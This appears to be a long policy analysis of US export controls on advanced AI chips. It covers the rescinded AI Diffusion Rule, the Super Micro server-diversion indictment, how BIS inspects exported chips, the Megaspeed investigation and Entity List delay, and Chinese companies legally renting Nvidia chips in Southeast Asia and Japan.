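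European Union officials feared that the rule would limit access to chips they needed, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes lobbying by companies with data centre projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India, where the rule restricted the amount of computing power and how the buildings could be used.

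### Abandoned, then rescinded

BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement "in the future", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

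The text nevertheless stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months. In the meantime, companies had to guess about compliance, making what the law firm Pillsbury describes as "risk-based decisions".

A replacement seemed close in early 2026. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review on 26 February, but withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the planned rule as a partial repeal of the Diffusion Rule and a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology.

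BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule through its rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and in which BIS stated that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) identifies two parts that BIS kept: an exception for chip manufacturers, and the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made chips under the EAR if they depend on American technology.

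The data centre programme most likely survives in its original form. BIS created it by a separate regulation in October 2024, three months before the Diffusion Rule, and the rescission is aimed at the changes that the Diffusion Rule made. Those changes included universal and national status, the company allocations and the country ceilings, but not the disclosures, half-yearly reports, on-site reviews or power of revocation. If this reading is right, the programme still has a use, because the November rule requires licences for chips going to locally owned data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil.

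### Customers who come and go between reports

A validated data centre reports to BIS by 15 July on the first half of the year and by 15 January on the second half. It lists the chips it holds, when they arrived and who received them. It also describes how it uses its computing power, and lists its "current customers" and what each one uses.

BIS can check the part of the data centre's report about chips fairly well. Foreign companies that reexport chips to the site file their own half-yearly reports of quantities and values, and American exporters leave shipping records. If the suppliers delivered 10,000 chips and the data centre lists 9,000, somebody has to explain the difference. BIS can't check the part about customers this way, because nobody else files a report on them.

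The word "current" causes a further difficulty. Suppose an operator lists the customers it has on the last day of the period. A customer who rents for 30 days, starting on a random date, has a chance of about

30 ÷ 182.5 = 16%

of being on the list. A customer who knows the reporting dates can reduce that to zero by leaving on 29 June and coming back in July. Neither the customer nor the operator has to write anything false, and the inventory is the same before and after.

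BIS could answer that each report must "cover" the whole six months, so the operator should include customers who have left. This reading is more sensible, but the report would arrive no sooner. BIS would not learn until mid-July about a customer who rented the chips only in January. By then the customer would have been gone for five and a half months, long enough to train a large model elsewhere using whatever it had learned.

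The duty to report material changes promptly might fill the gap. A new customer who takes half the building surely counts as a material change. It is much less clear that a small customer does, and a public cloud that reported every new account would overwhelm BIS with notices. Even a complete and timely list might include a reseller but not the people who use the chips.

An on-site review can recover some of this if the operator has kept its access logs and billing records. An inspector could see which accounts were active in January and how much each used. But BIS first has to decide which data centre to visit, and a provider that rented to a forbidden customer for a few weeks may file the same report as one that never did.

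## Inspection after export: the Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. On paper the servers belonged to a buyer in Southeast Asia, where inspectors from the manufacturer and the US Commerce Department went to see them.

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor who worked as a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men directed a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of these allegedly went from the United States to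 the manufacturer's site in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to customers in China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. An FBI official put the number of diverted servers in the hundreds. The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, so the value of what reached China could be lower.

As Company-1's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put holds on shipments to Company-1 and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. The manufacturer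 audited Company-1 in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected its purchases in December. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw stand-ins for servers that had already gone to China.

The $510 million worth of servers allegedly left about seven months before the December visit. An officer who saw through the deception at once could have started an investigation but could not have stopped those shipments. Prosecutors brought charges about three months after the visit, so the deception protected the defendants only briefly, if at all.

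### Where the prosecution stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed documents from Super Micro.

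Sun has pleaded guilty, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against the other two. Super Micro is not a defendant. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme.

According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023. If the trial begins on time, a jury will hear the evidence nearly three and a half years later. During that time Nvidia moved from the H100 to the much faster B200, and both chips appear in the indictment.

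### How BIS checks a shipment

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. A pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is genuine before the goods leave. A post-shipment verification, like the one Company-1 received in December 2025, takes place after delivery.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure. Specialists study shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to find risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended. The result is "favorable" if everything is in order and "unfavorable" if the officer finds signs of a violation. It is "unverified" if the officer cannot finish the check, for example because the buyer does not cooperate or cannot be found.

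An unfavourable result should lead to an investigation. Both unfavourable and unverified results should also put the buyer on a watch list, so that BIS examines its future licence applications more closely. The watch list lets an ex post check influence ex ante licensing, since a buyer who refuses an inspection may have trouble getting the next shipment.

### Papers, visits, cameras and returns

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of checking where chips are. Their effectiveness ratings account for state-backed buyers, companies that hide behind intermediaries, and firms set up purely to broker illegal sales.

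| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive |

To trace documents, an auditor picks some chips at random and follows their paperwork from the factory to the final building. The auditor compares the licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of use, then checks all of these against the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. A mismatch in quantity or destination calls for an explanation. But people can forge documents, and once a foreign reseller owns the chips, the American auditor may have no right to see its books. Avellar and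 Grunewald think the method is most useful for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden buyers.

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its licence, inventory, floor plan and delivery records, along with the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors can come by appointment or unannounced. At the site, they compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, photograph what they find and file a report. Any discrepancy can lead to a further visit.

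The high rating for on-site inspection is surprising given the Super Micro allegations, which Avellar and Grunewald cite as a warning. They recommend that inspectors check who they are dealing with, test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A stronger test would ask a running chip for attestation, a cryptographic proof of its identity. The rating therefore seems to describe an inspection with these precautions, which offers much more assurance than an officer reading labels in a warehouse. It is based on the authors' judgement, not on trials.

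Video lets auditors inspect a server room without travelling to it. Fixed cameras can watch the room continuously, with each camera in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee carries a camera through the building and the auditor decides where to go, which rack to open and which serial number to show. Unexpected requests make it harder to pass off a recording as live video, but they offer less protection against software that can generate false video in real time. This weakness is the main reason for the medium rating. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage cryptographically, so that a cheat would have to compromise the camera as well as deceive the auditor.

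Under a random return request, BIS would draw a serial number from a central register, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check that the chip is genuine and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. The short deadline would make it harder, but not impossible, to fetch a chip from another country. BIS would first have to build the register, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a substitute.

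Avellar and Grunewald propose combining these methods, with continuous location checks based on signal delay as a first alarm, followed by video and, if suspicion remains, a visit. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s, partly because it concentrated on inspecting facilities and gave too little weight to other information about the country. An export inspector who visits only the warehouse listed on the export form could similarly miss chips held elsewhere.

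### How many chips to look at

In a building with tens of thousands of chips, nobody will read every serial number. Suppose that a share d of the chips on the inventory is missing and an inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick is a chip that is still there with probability 1 − d, so all n are there with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − d)^n.

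With a sample of 60 chips, the inspector has a chance of about 95% of finding a gap if 5% of the chips are missing, but only about 45% if 1% are missing. To reach 95% in the second case, the sample has to grow to about 300. (The formula treats the picks as independent, which slightly understates the chance when the sample is a large part of the stock.)

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre, so an inspector learns about as much from sampling sixty chips at a site with 100,000 as at one with 10,000. Sampling therefore takes little work for large sites. But if 1% of the chips were missing from the larger site, that would be 1,000 chips, enough for a serious AI project, and the owner would have a better than even chance of passing. Limiting the share of missing chips therefore does little to limit their number at very large sites.

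The inspector must also pick from a list of the chips that should be there, because someone who walks along the racks and reads 60 labels will only find chips that are present. A reliable list is hard to get. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over the years, not what a site holds today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with validated status do have to keep them, but for other buyers the inspector may depend on a list from the company under inspection.

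All of this assumes that the inspector can recognise a gap. If the inspector spots a substitute with probability q, the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − dq)^n.

With 5% of the chips replaced and q at one half, an inspector who samples 60 chips has about a 78% chance of finding at least one substitute. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the inspector's judgment of each chip is independent of the others. If the substitutes all look alike, an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

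If, as prosecutors allege, nearly all the servers had gone from Company-1's warehouse, d was close to one, and one reliable test of one machine would probably have been enough. A larger sample with the same test would have added very little. BIS should therefore use any extra inspection time to test a few chips properly before it reads more serial numbers.

By the same arithmetic, return requests would be more of a burden than Avellar and Grunewald suggest. They argue that the requests would add only a small fraction to the chips that data centres already remove because of faults. They rely on a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so 60 return requests would more than double its removals. The site would need about 133,000 chips for the requests to add only a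 tenth.

Still, 60 chips are only 0.6% of such a site, and each would be away only briefly. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. The burden seems tolerable for a company that wants to keep its access to Nvidia's products, even if it is larger than they imply.

### How many inspectors BIS has

In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, or about one in 10,300, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. BIS selected 238 the year before. These figures cover all kinds of goods, and BIS chooses shipments that look risky, so a large consignment of AI chips is probably much more likely to be inspected than the average suggests. The figures also exclude exports to other destinations, so they would not have included Company-1's servers, whose declared destination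 was in Southeast Asia.

BIS did not follow up even these checks reliably. Of the 642 it selected for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its computer system months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. In the other 76 cases, specialists had not finished the paperwork on time, and half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS did not start an investigation in five cases where it should have, and in 13 cases it did not put Chinese parties with poor results on the watch list. The system cannot send reminders, so supervisors had to check cases one by one. BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. They have accepted its recommendations and added the missing names or opened investigations.

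A buyer who fails an inspection but is never added to the watch list may get the next shipment as easily as before. Better follow-up on failed inspections would cost much less than hiring new inspectors, so it is a sensible place to start.

The number of inspectors is small but growing. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in late 2024, according to a Senate report that Fortune (2024) described, and 12 in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). By July 2026 it had 25, and its head told Congress that it wanted 65. In his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and asked to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669.

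These sums are part of a $450 million request for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027. If Congress approves the request, the budget would nearly double from its 2026 level, which Torres (2026) gives as $235 million in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The money would also pay for 290 more enforcement agents within the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585. But BIS had no long-term workforce plan. It worked out its staffing needs one year at a time, as part of its budget request, and had last tried to plan for the whole bureau in 2016. That makes it difficult to judge what work 65 officers would need to cover, or whether they would be enough.

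If each officer made one visit a week for 45 weeks, 25 officers would make roughly 1,125 visits a year, and 65 would make 2,925. Even if all of them checked only exports to China and Hong Kong, they would reach about one export in 610, and no officers would be left to inspect sites elsewhere, such as a warehouse in Malaysia. They could still visit every large buyer of AI chips, because there are few, but they could not visit every small buyer and reseller. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that even $450 million would not close the gap.

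### Private auditors

Under one proposal, private firms would do much of the inspection. BIS would accredit independent auditors, who would trace documents, inspect data centres and direct video walkthroughs. They could also audit an exporter's checks on its customers. BIS would receive their reports through an online platform and send its own officers where something looked wrong. No such accreditation system exists yet. The auditors would need access to confidential shipping data, so BIS would have to find a secure way to share it.

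Congress may create demand for such firms. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026, would require checks on exported chips. These include periodic on-site audits or inventories, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). Sixty-five officers who also have many other goods to check could hardly do all of these checks themselves.

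Private auditors can grow in number with the trade, without waiting for an annual budget. The Super Micro allegations also support using outside auditors. The manufacturer's compliance staff noticed something odd about Company-1 and held up its orders, but prosecutors say that more powerful colleagues worked to remove the holds. An auditor who reported directly to BIS would be harder to overrule.

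If the exporter or the data centre chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. The fee-only condition for laboratories that test H200s deals with part of this problem, because the laboratories have no stake in the sale, but they may still want to be hired again.

A numerical example shows how large the temptation could be. Imagine that one dishonest report keeps a client worth $1 million in future fees, and that BIS re-inspects 5% of audited sites and always uncovers the truth. Honesty pays better only if getting caught would cost the auditor more than

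$1 million ÷ 0.05 = $20 million.

A large accounting firm could easily lose that much business along with its accreditation, but the threat would hardly deter a small firm with three clients, which has less business to lose.

BIS could reduce the conflict by choosing each company's auditor and paying the auditor from a common fund that all audited companies contribute to at a fixed rate. The auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the company. BIS could also re-inspect more often. If private firms made 2,000 visits a year, rechecking 10% would take 200 visits, which its present staff could make, and would cut the $20 million to $10 million. Without such measures, accredited auditors might often certify companies without checking them properly.

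Super Micro's history is a reason for caution about reviews that a company organises. In 2024 a member of its board led an inquiry that examined 11 export transactions. Gerut reports that it found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. According to the dates in the court records, the alleged scheme was then under way. The inquiry may have been entirely honest, but its sample was small. If 5% of a company's export transactions are unlawful, a random sample of 11 will include at least one only 43% of the time, and even then a false document may look correct. An accredited auditor would do better only with a larger sample and evidence from outside the company.

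### When nothing is missing

All the methods in the table establish where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald treat who uses them as a separate question that requires other tools, such as audits of the computing power a provider supplies to each customer.

Company-1 could, in principle, have kept every server in Southeast Asia. It could have leased a real data centre, installed the machines and rented them over the internet to the same customers in China. Until November 2026 such a rental would usually have been lawful. The documents would have matched the shipments, and the cameras would have shown working racks. Any chip that BIS asked for could have reached the embassy the same day. An inspector would have calculated the chance of finding a gap with d equal to zero, and

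1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0

for a sample of any size. Standing in front of the racks, the inspector could have confirmed that the machines were busy, but not who was logged in to them.

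## Megaspeed: an investigation slower than the business it examined

Megaspeed International, a cloud provider based in Singapore, built a business much like the one Company-1 could have built. It keeps Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese companies. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began to investigate whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. BIS put the company on the Entity List in November 2026, and by then nobody had announced a criminal charge against it.

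Megaspeed dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. A New York Times investigation, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, found that a new Malaysian subsidiary then quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company.

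By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. That is far more than the roughly 50,000 H200s that the Diffusion Rule's ceiling would have allowed a whole country. Thairath Online, summarising a Bloomberg report, attributes the import figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

### From suspicion to blacklist

Most of the dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) and from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

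| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Megaspeed starts importing Nvidia chips |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs service open their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed and interviews its chief executive, Alice Huang |
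| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| October 2025 | The American and Singaporean inquiries become public |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find too little evidence to charge Huang |
| 12 November 2026 | Singapore publishes an account of its inquiry |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List |

The June inspection was a post-shipment verification, and Megaspeed took part voluntarily. Singapore learned only that day that the United States was interested in the company, although Singapore police had been investigating the company for four months. The police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport because she did not live in Singapore. Neither government's statement gives the result of the inspection.

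The ministry's November 2026 account was the most detailed, but the police had already confirmed their inquiry to CNBC in October 2025, according to Newsio.

### Diverted, or only rented?

Reports on Megaspeed often combine two accusations. One is that it moved chips to China, which would be illegal without a licence. The other is that it rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere, which was generally lawful until November 2026.

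The public evidence of diversion is indirect. According to MEXC, Bloomberg found a gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and the hardware that seemed to be in use. The gap could mean smuggling, but the missing chips might also be in storage or in a building the reporters did not know about. Singapore's police have been investigating whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere else, contrary to what companies had declared.

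Even a gap of one percent of the reported imports would amount to 1,360 chips, worth about $46 million. By comparison, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, documented 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. The group considers this total almost certainly too low.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). An honest census could largely settle the first accusation, though Megaspeed chose the firm that will lead it.

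In late 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson reportedly said the company had found no evidence of diversion, months after it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Both can be true, because a seller can drop a customer on suspicion alone.

The rentals are much less in doubt. Megaspeed's customers include Alibaba, and Nvidia described the service as permitted cloud activity. A chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia may give China nearly as much access to computing power as one smuggled into Shenzhen.

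Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the data centre is in Malaysia. If Megaspeed had a hidden Chinese parent, the original sales could have been unlawful even if no chip ever left the data centre. C4ADS reports that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, while Nvidia's spokesperson said it had no Chinese shareholders. Having ties to China doesn't necessarily mean having a Chinese parent company, so this too remains unproven.

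The Entity List entry does not settle any of these questions, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list a company without a conviction. According to a BIS notice on the list, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company poses a significant risk of acting against American interests. BIS cited the risk that Megaspeed and six other companies were or might become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

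Exporters now need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. The entry therefore controls the companies' future purchases ex ante, although it resulted from an ex post investigation.

### Counting the months

The joint statement does not give the month in 2024 when the Commerce Department opened its investigation, so the delays can only be given as ranges. Nvidia's "no sell" decision and the inspection came 6 to 17 months after the investigation began. The Entity List entry came 23 to 34 months after the investigation began and 17 months after the inspection. By December 2026, two to three years after the first suspicion, no penalty had been announced.

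Megaspeed bought most of its chips during this time. More than half of the 136,000 were Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began shipping in volume only around the end of 2024, so at least 68,000 must have arrived around when the investigation opened or later. At the average price of roughly $34,000, they would have cost $2.3 billion. Some may even have arrived after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, because the customs data run to November 2025 and a buyer can also get chips from server makers and resellers.

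How much computing the chips delivered is not public, but a cautious estimate is possible. Suppose that Megaspeed rented out only 10,000 of them, about 7% of its imports, each as fast as an H200 and running at 40% of its peak. In the 517 days between the inspection and the Entity List filing, they would have performed

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 517 × 86,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights began at 10^26 FLOP. A single customer using all of this capacity could have trained a model well above that threshold before BIS acted.

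But an earlier listing would not have prevented this. It would have stopped further purchases and made spare parts harder to get, but the chips already in Malaysia would have kept running. To limit the computing that Megaspeed could supply, BIS had to act before the chips arrived, and it apparently had the chance to do so for most of them.

Nvidia acted fastest, ending its sales to Megaspeed within two months of the Commerce Department's request for records, at almost no cost to the government. If Commerce had sent the same request in 2024, Nvidia might have stopped before most of the Blackwell chips were delivered. Asking a supplier for its records can alert the customer, which is a reason to wait, but Commerce took that risk anyway in May 2025.

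### The dispute over the blacklist

The 17 months between the inspection and the Entity List entry are hard to explain by a lack of information. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chips reaching China through Megaspeed (Cotton, 2025). According to unnamed sources cited in *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick to act since that autumn, but he resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China.

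They also described a meeting in early November 2026 at which Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. The Commerce Department denies the conversation took place. A week later Bessent complained publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

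The rules give Commerce less formal power than that suggests. The End-User Review Committee decides on additions by majority vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The Treasury joins the four regular departments where appropriate. State, Defense and the Treasury had three of five votes on Megaspeed if the Treasury took part, but State and Defense had only two of four if it did not. Even a majority achieves little if Commerce, as chair, does not bring the case to a vote, which is probably what Bessent meant.

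President Trump gave some support to the reported motive. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A government can reasonably value a trade truce over one blacklisting, but that is a diplomatic reason for delay, unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

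A second dispute concerns the investigation itself. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that it stopped or changed hands after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, according to a Taiwanese news article, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026). *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Commerce officials deny that senior colleagues interfered in the case or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Commerce paused at the Justice Department's request, which would be normal because two teams questioning the same witnesses can damage a criminal case. The joint statement presents the transfer as the next step after the inspection and does not mention a pause.

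### The case for going slowly

The best defence of the delay comes from Singapore's ministry, which points out that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The police therefore could not charge anyone merely for breaking American rules. They had to show that somebody had made a false declaration in Singapore, which required records from the country the servers came from and the countries where they ended up.

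Those records were hard to get. The police wanted information from Super Micro, but the company provided "limited cooperation". Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from that September, but by November 2026 it had received little. The United States needed Singapore's help to inspect Megaspeed, so each government was partly waiting for the other.

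The suspects were also hard to reach. Apart from Huang, Singapore is investigating six people, none of whom has been in the country since February 2025. The police concluded after a year that they could not prove Huang had committed an offence relating to the declarations. They gave her a warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They had already kept the passport for eight months, and holding it indefinitely without enough evidence to charge her would have been hard to justify.

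In the much quicker Super Micro case, prosecutors had an American company's records and a defendant in the United States. The evidence and suspects in the Megaspeed investigation were spread over several countries, so its slower pace is unsurprising.

This defence works well for the criminal investigation but badly for the Entity List. BIS did not have to prove a crime to list Megaspeed, and by the end of June 2025 it had inspected the company and questioned its chief executive. Secrecy was no longer a good reason to wait either, since Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the inspection.

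The two departments also argue that their enforcement deters others. In their statement, they cite 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and an eighteen-fold increase in export control fines compared with the Biden administration. But the fines cover all kinds of goods, and a few large cases, such as the one against Applied Materials, can make up most of the total.

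Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over purchases of servers, and by July 2026 the authorities had seized or blocked more than $56 million in assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026). It charged a fifth person and two more companies in November, according to the force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026).

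These cases should worry anyone who plans to lie about where a server is going. They should worry a cloud provider less if it keeps its chips in place and rents them to Chinese customers, because none of the announced charges is for renting out chips.

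## Chinese companies renting chips they may not buy

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence to sell the company those chips. INF Tech rented them from an Indonesian telecommunications company, and lawyers considered the deal completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have also rented Nvidia chips outside China, and Tencent has rented more than six times as many as INF Tech.

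### Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia

The chips in Jakarta passed through two companies before INF Tech could use them. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Californian company that builds servers. Aivres sold 32 racks with 72 chips each (2,304 in all) to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 per chip including the surrounding equipment. Sources told the Journal that Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, and that Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed a contract. The racks were in place by October 2025.

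INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care. It told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with American export controls. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. University representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, although INF Tech signed the contract. Neither company was on the Entity List, nor was the university. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers go through the same checks.

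The seller, Aivres, had a Chinese connection too. Inspur, a Chinese company on the American trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of its parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The racks stayed in Jakarta, but the article confuses renting with smuggling and says the chips made their way to China.

Tencent rents chips in a data centre near Osaka from Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure only in 2024, according to Benzinga (2025), which cites the Financial Times. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the deal at $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips. That is $80,000 per chip, nearly twice what Indosat paid to own similar hardware,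 so Tencent has probably committed to renting them for years. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) assumed a price of $5 an hour for the older H100. At that rate, $80,000 would rent one chip for 16,000 hours, or almost two years of continuous use.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced language models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes one site where the chips stay in Malaysia and ByteDance uses them remotely. American officials had worried about this kind of remote use in 2024. They required G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips and receive $1.5 billion from Microsoft. Without a rule on renting,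 the United States could influence who used chips abroad only by bargaining with one company at a time.

Smaller investors have also begun to fund chip rentals. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Adam Ooi, who put $5 million into the fund in January 2025, said its managers had convinced him to "move fast before the rules tighten up". The article also reports that Chinese engineers have flown to where their rented chips are, carrying their data on hard drives in their suitcases.

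### Why lawyers called it legal

The rentals relied on BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, which treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. BIS took a similar view of software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a foreigner could use a program on an American company's server without this counting as an export, provided the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In both cases the question was whether the customer obtained the controlled item itself, and using it over a network did not count as obtaining it.

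The INF Tech deal passes this test at each stage. Nvidia's sale to Aivres was not an export, because it was between two companies in the United States. Tan notes that this would be true even if the buyer were a foreign company's subsidiary. The delivery to Indosat, an Indonesian company, was an export, but it needed no licence in 2025 because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. INF Tech then received access to the chips as a service.

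If INF Tech had bought the 32 racks itself and put them in the same building in Jakarta, the exporter would have needed a licence, because INF Tech has its headquarters in China. Only the owner of the chips would have been different, since their location and users would have been the same.

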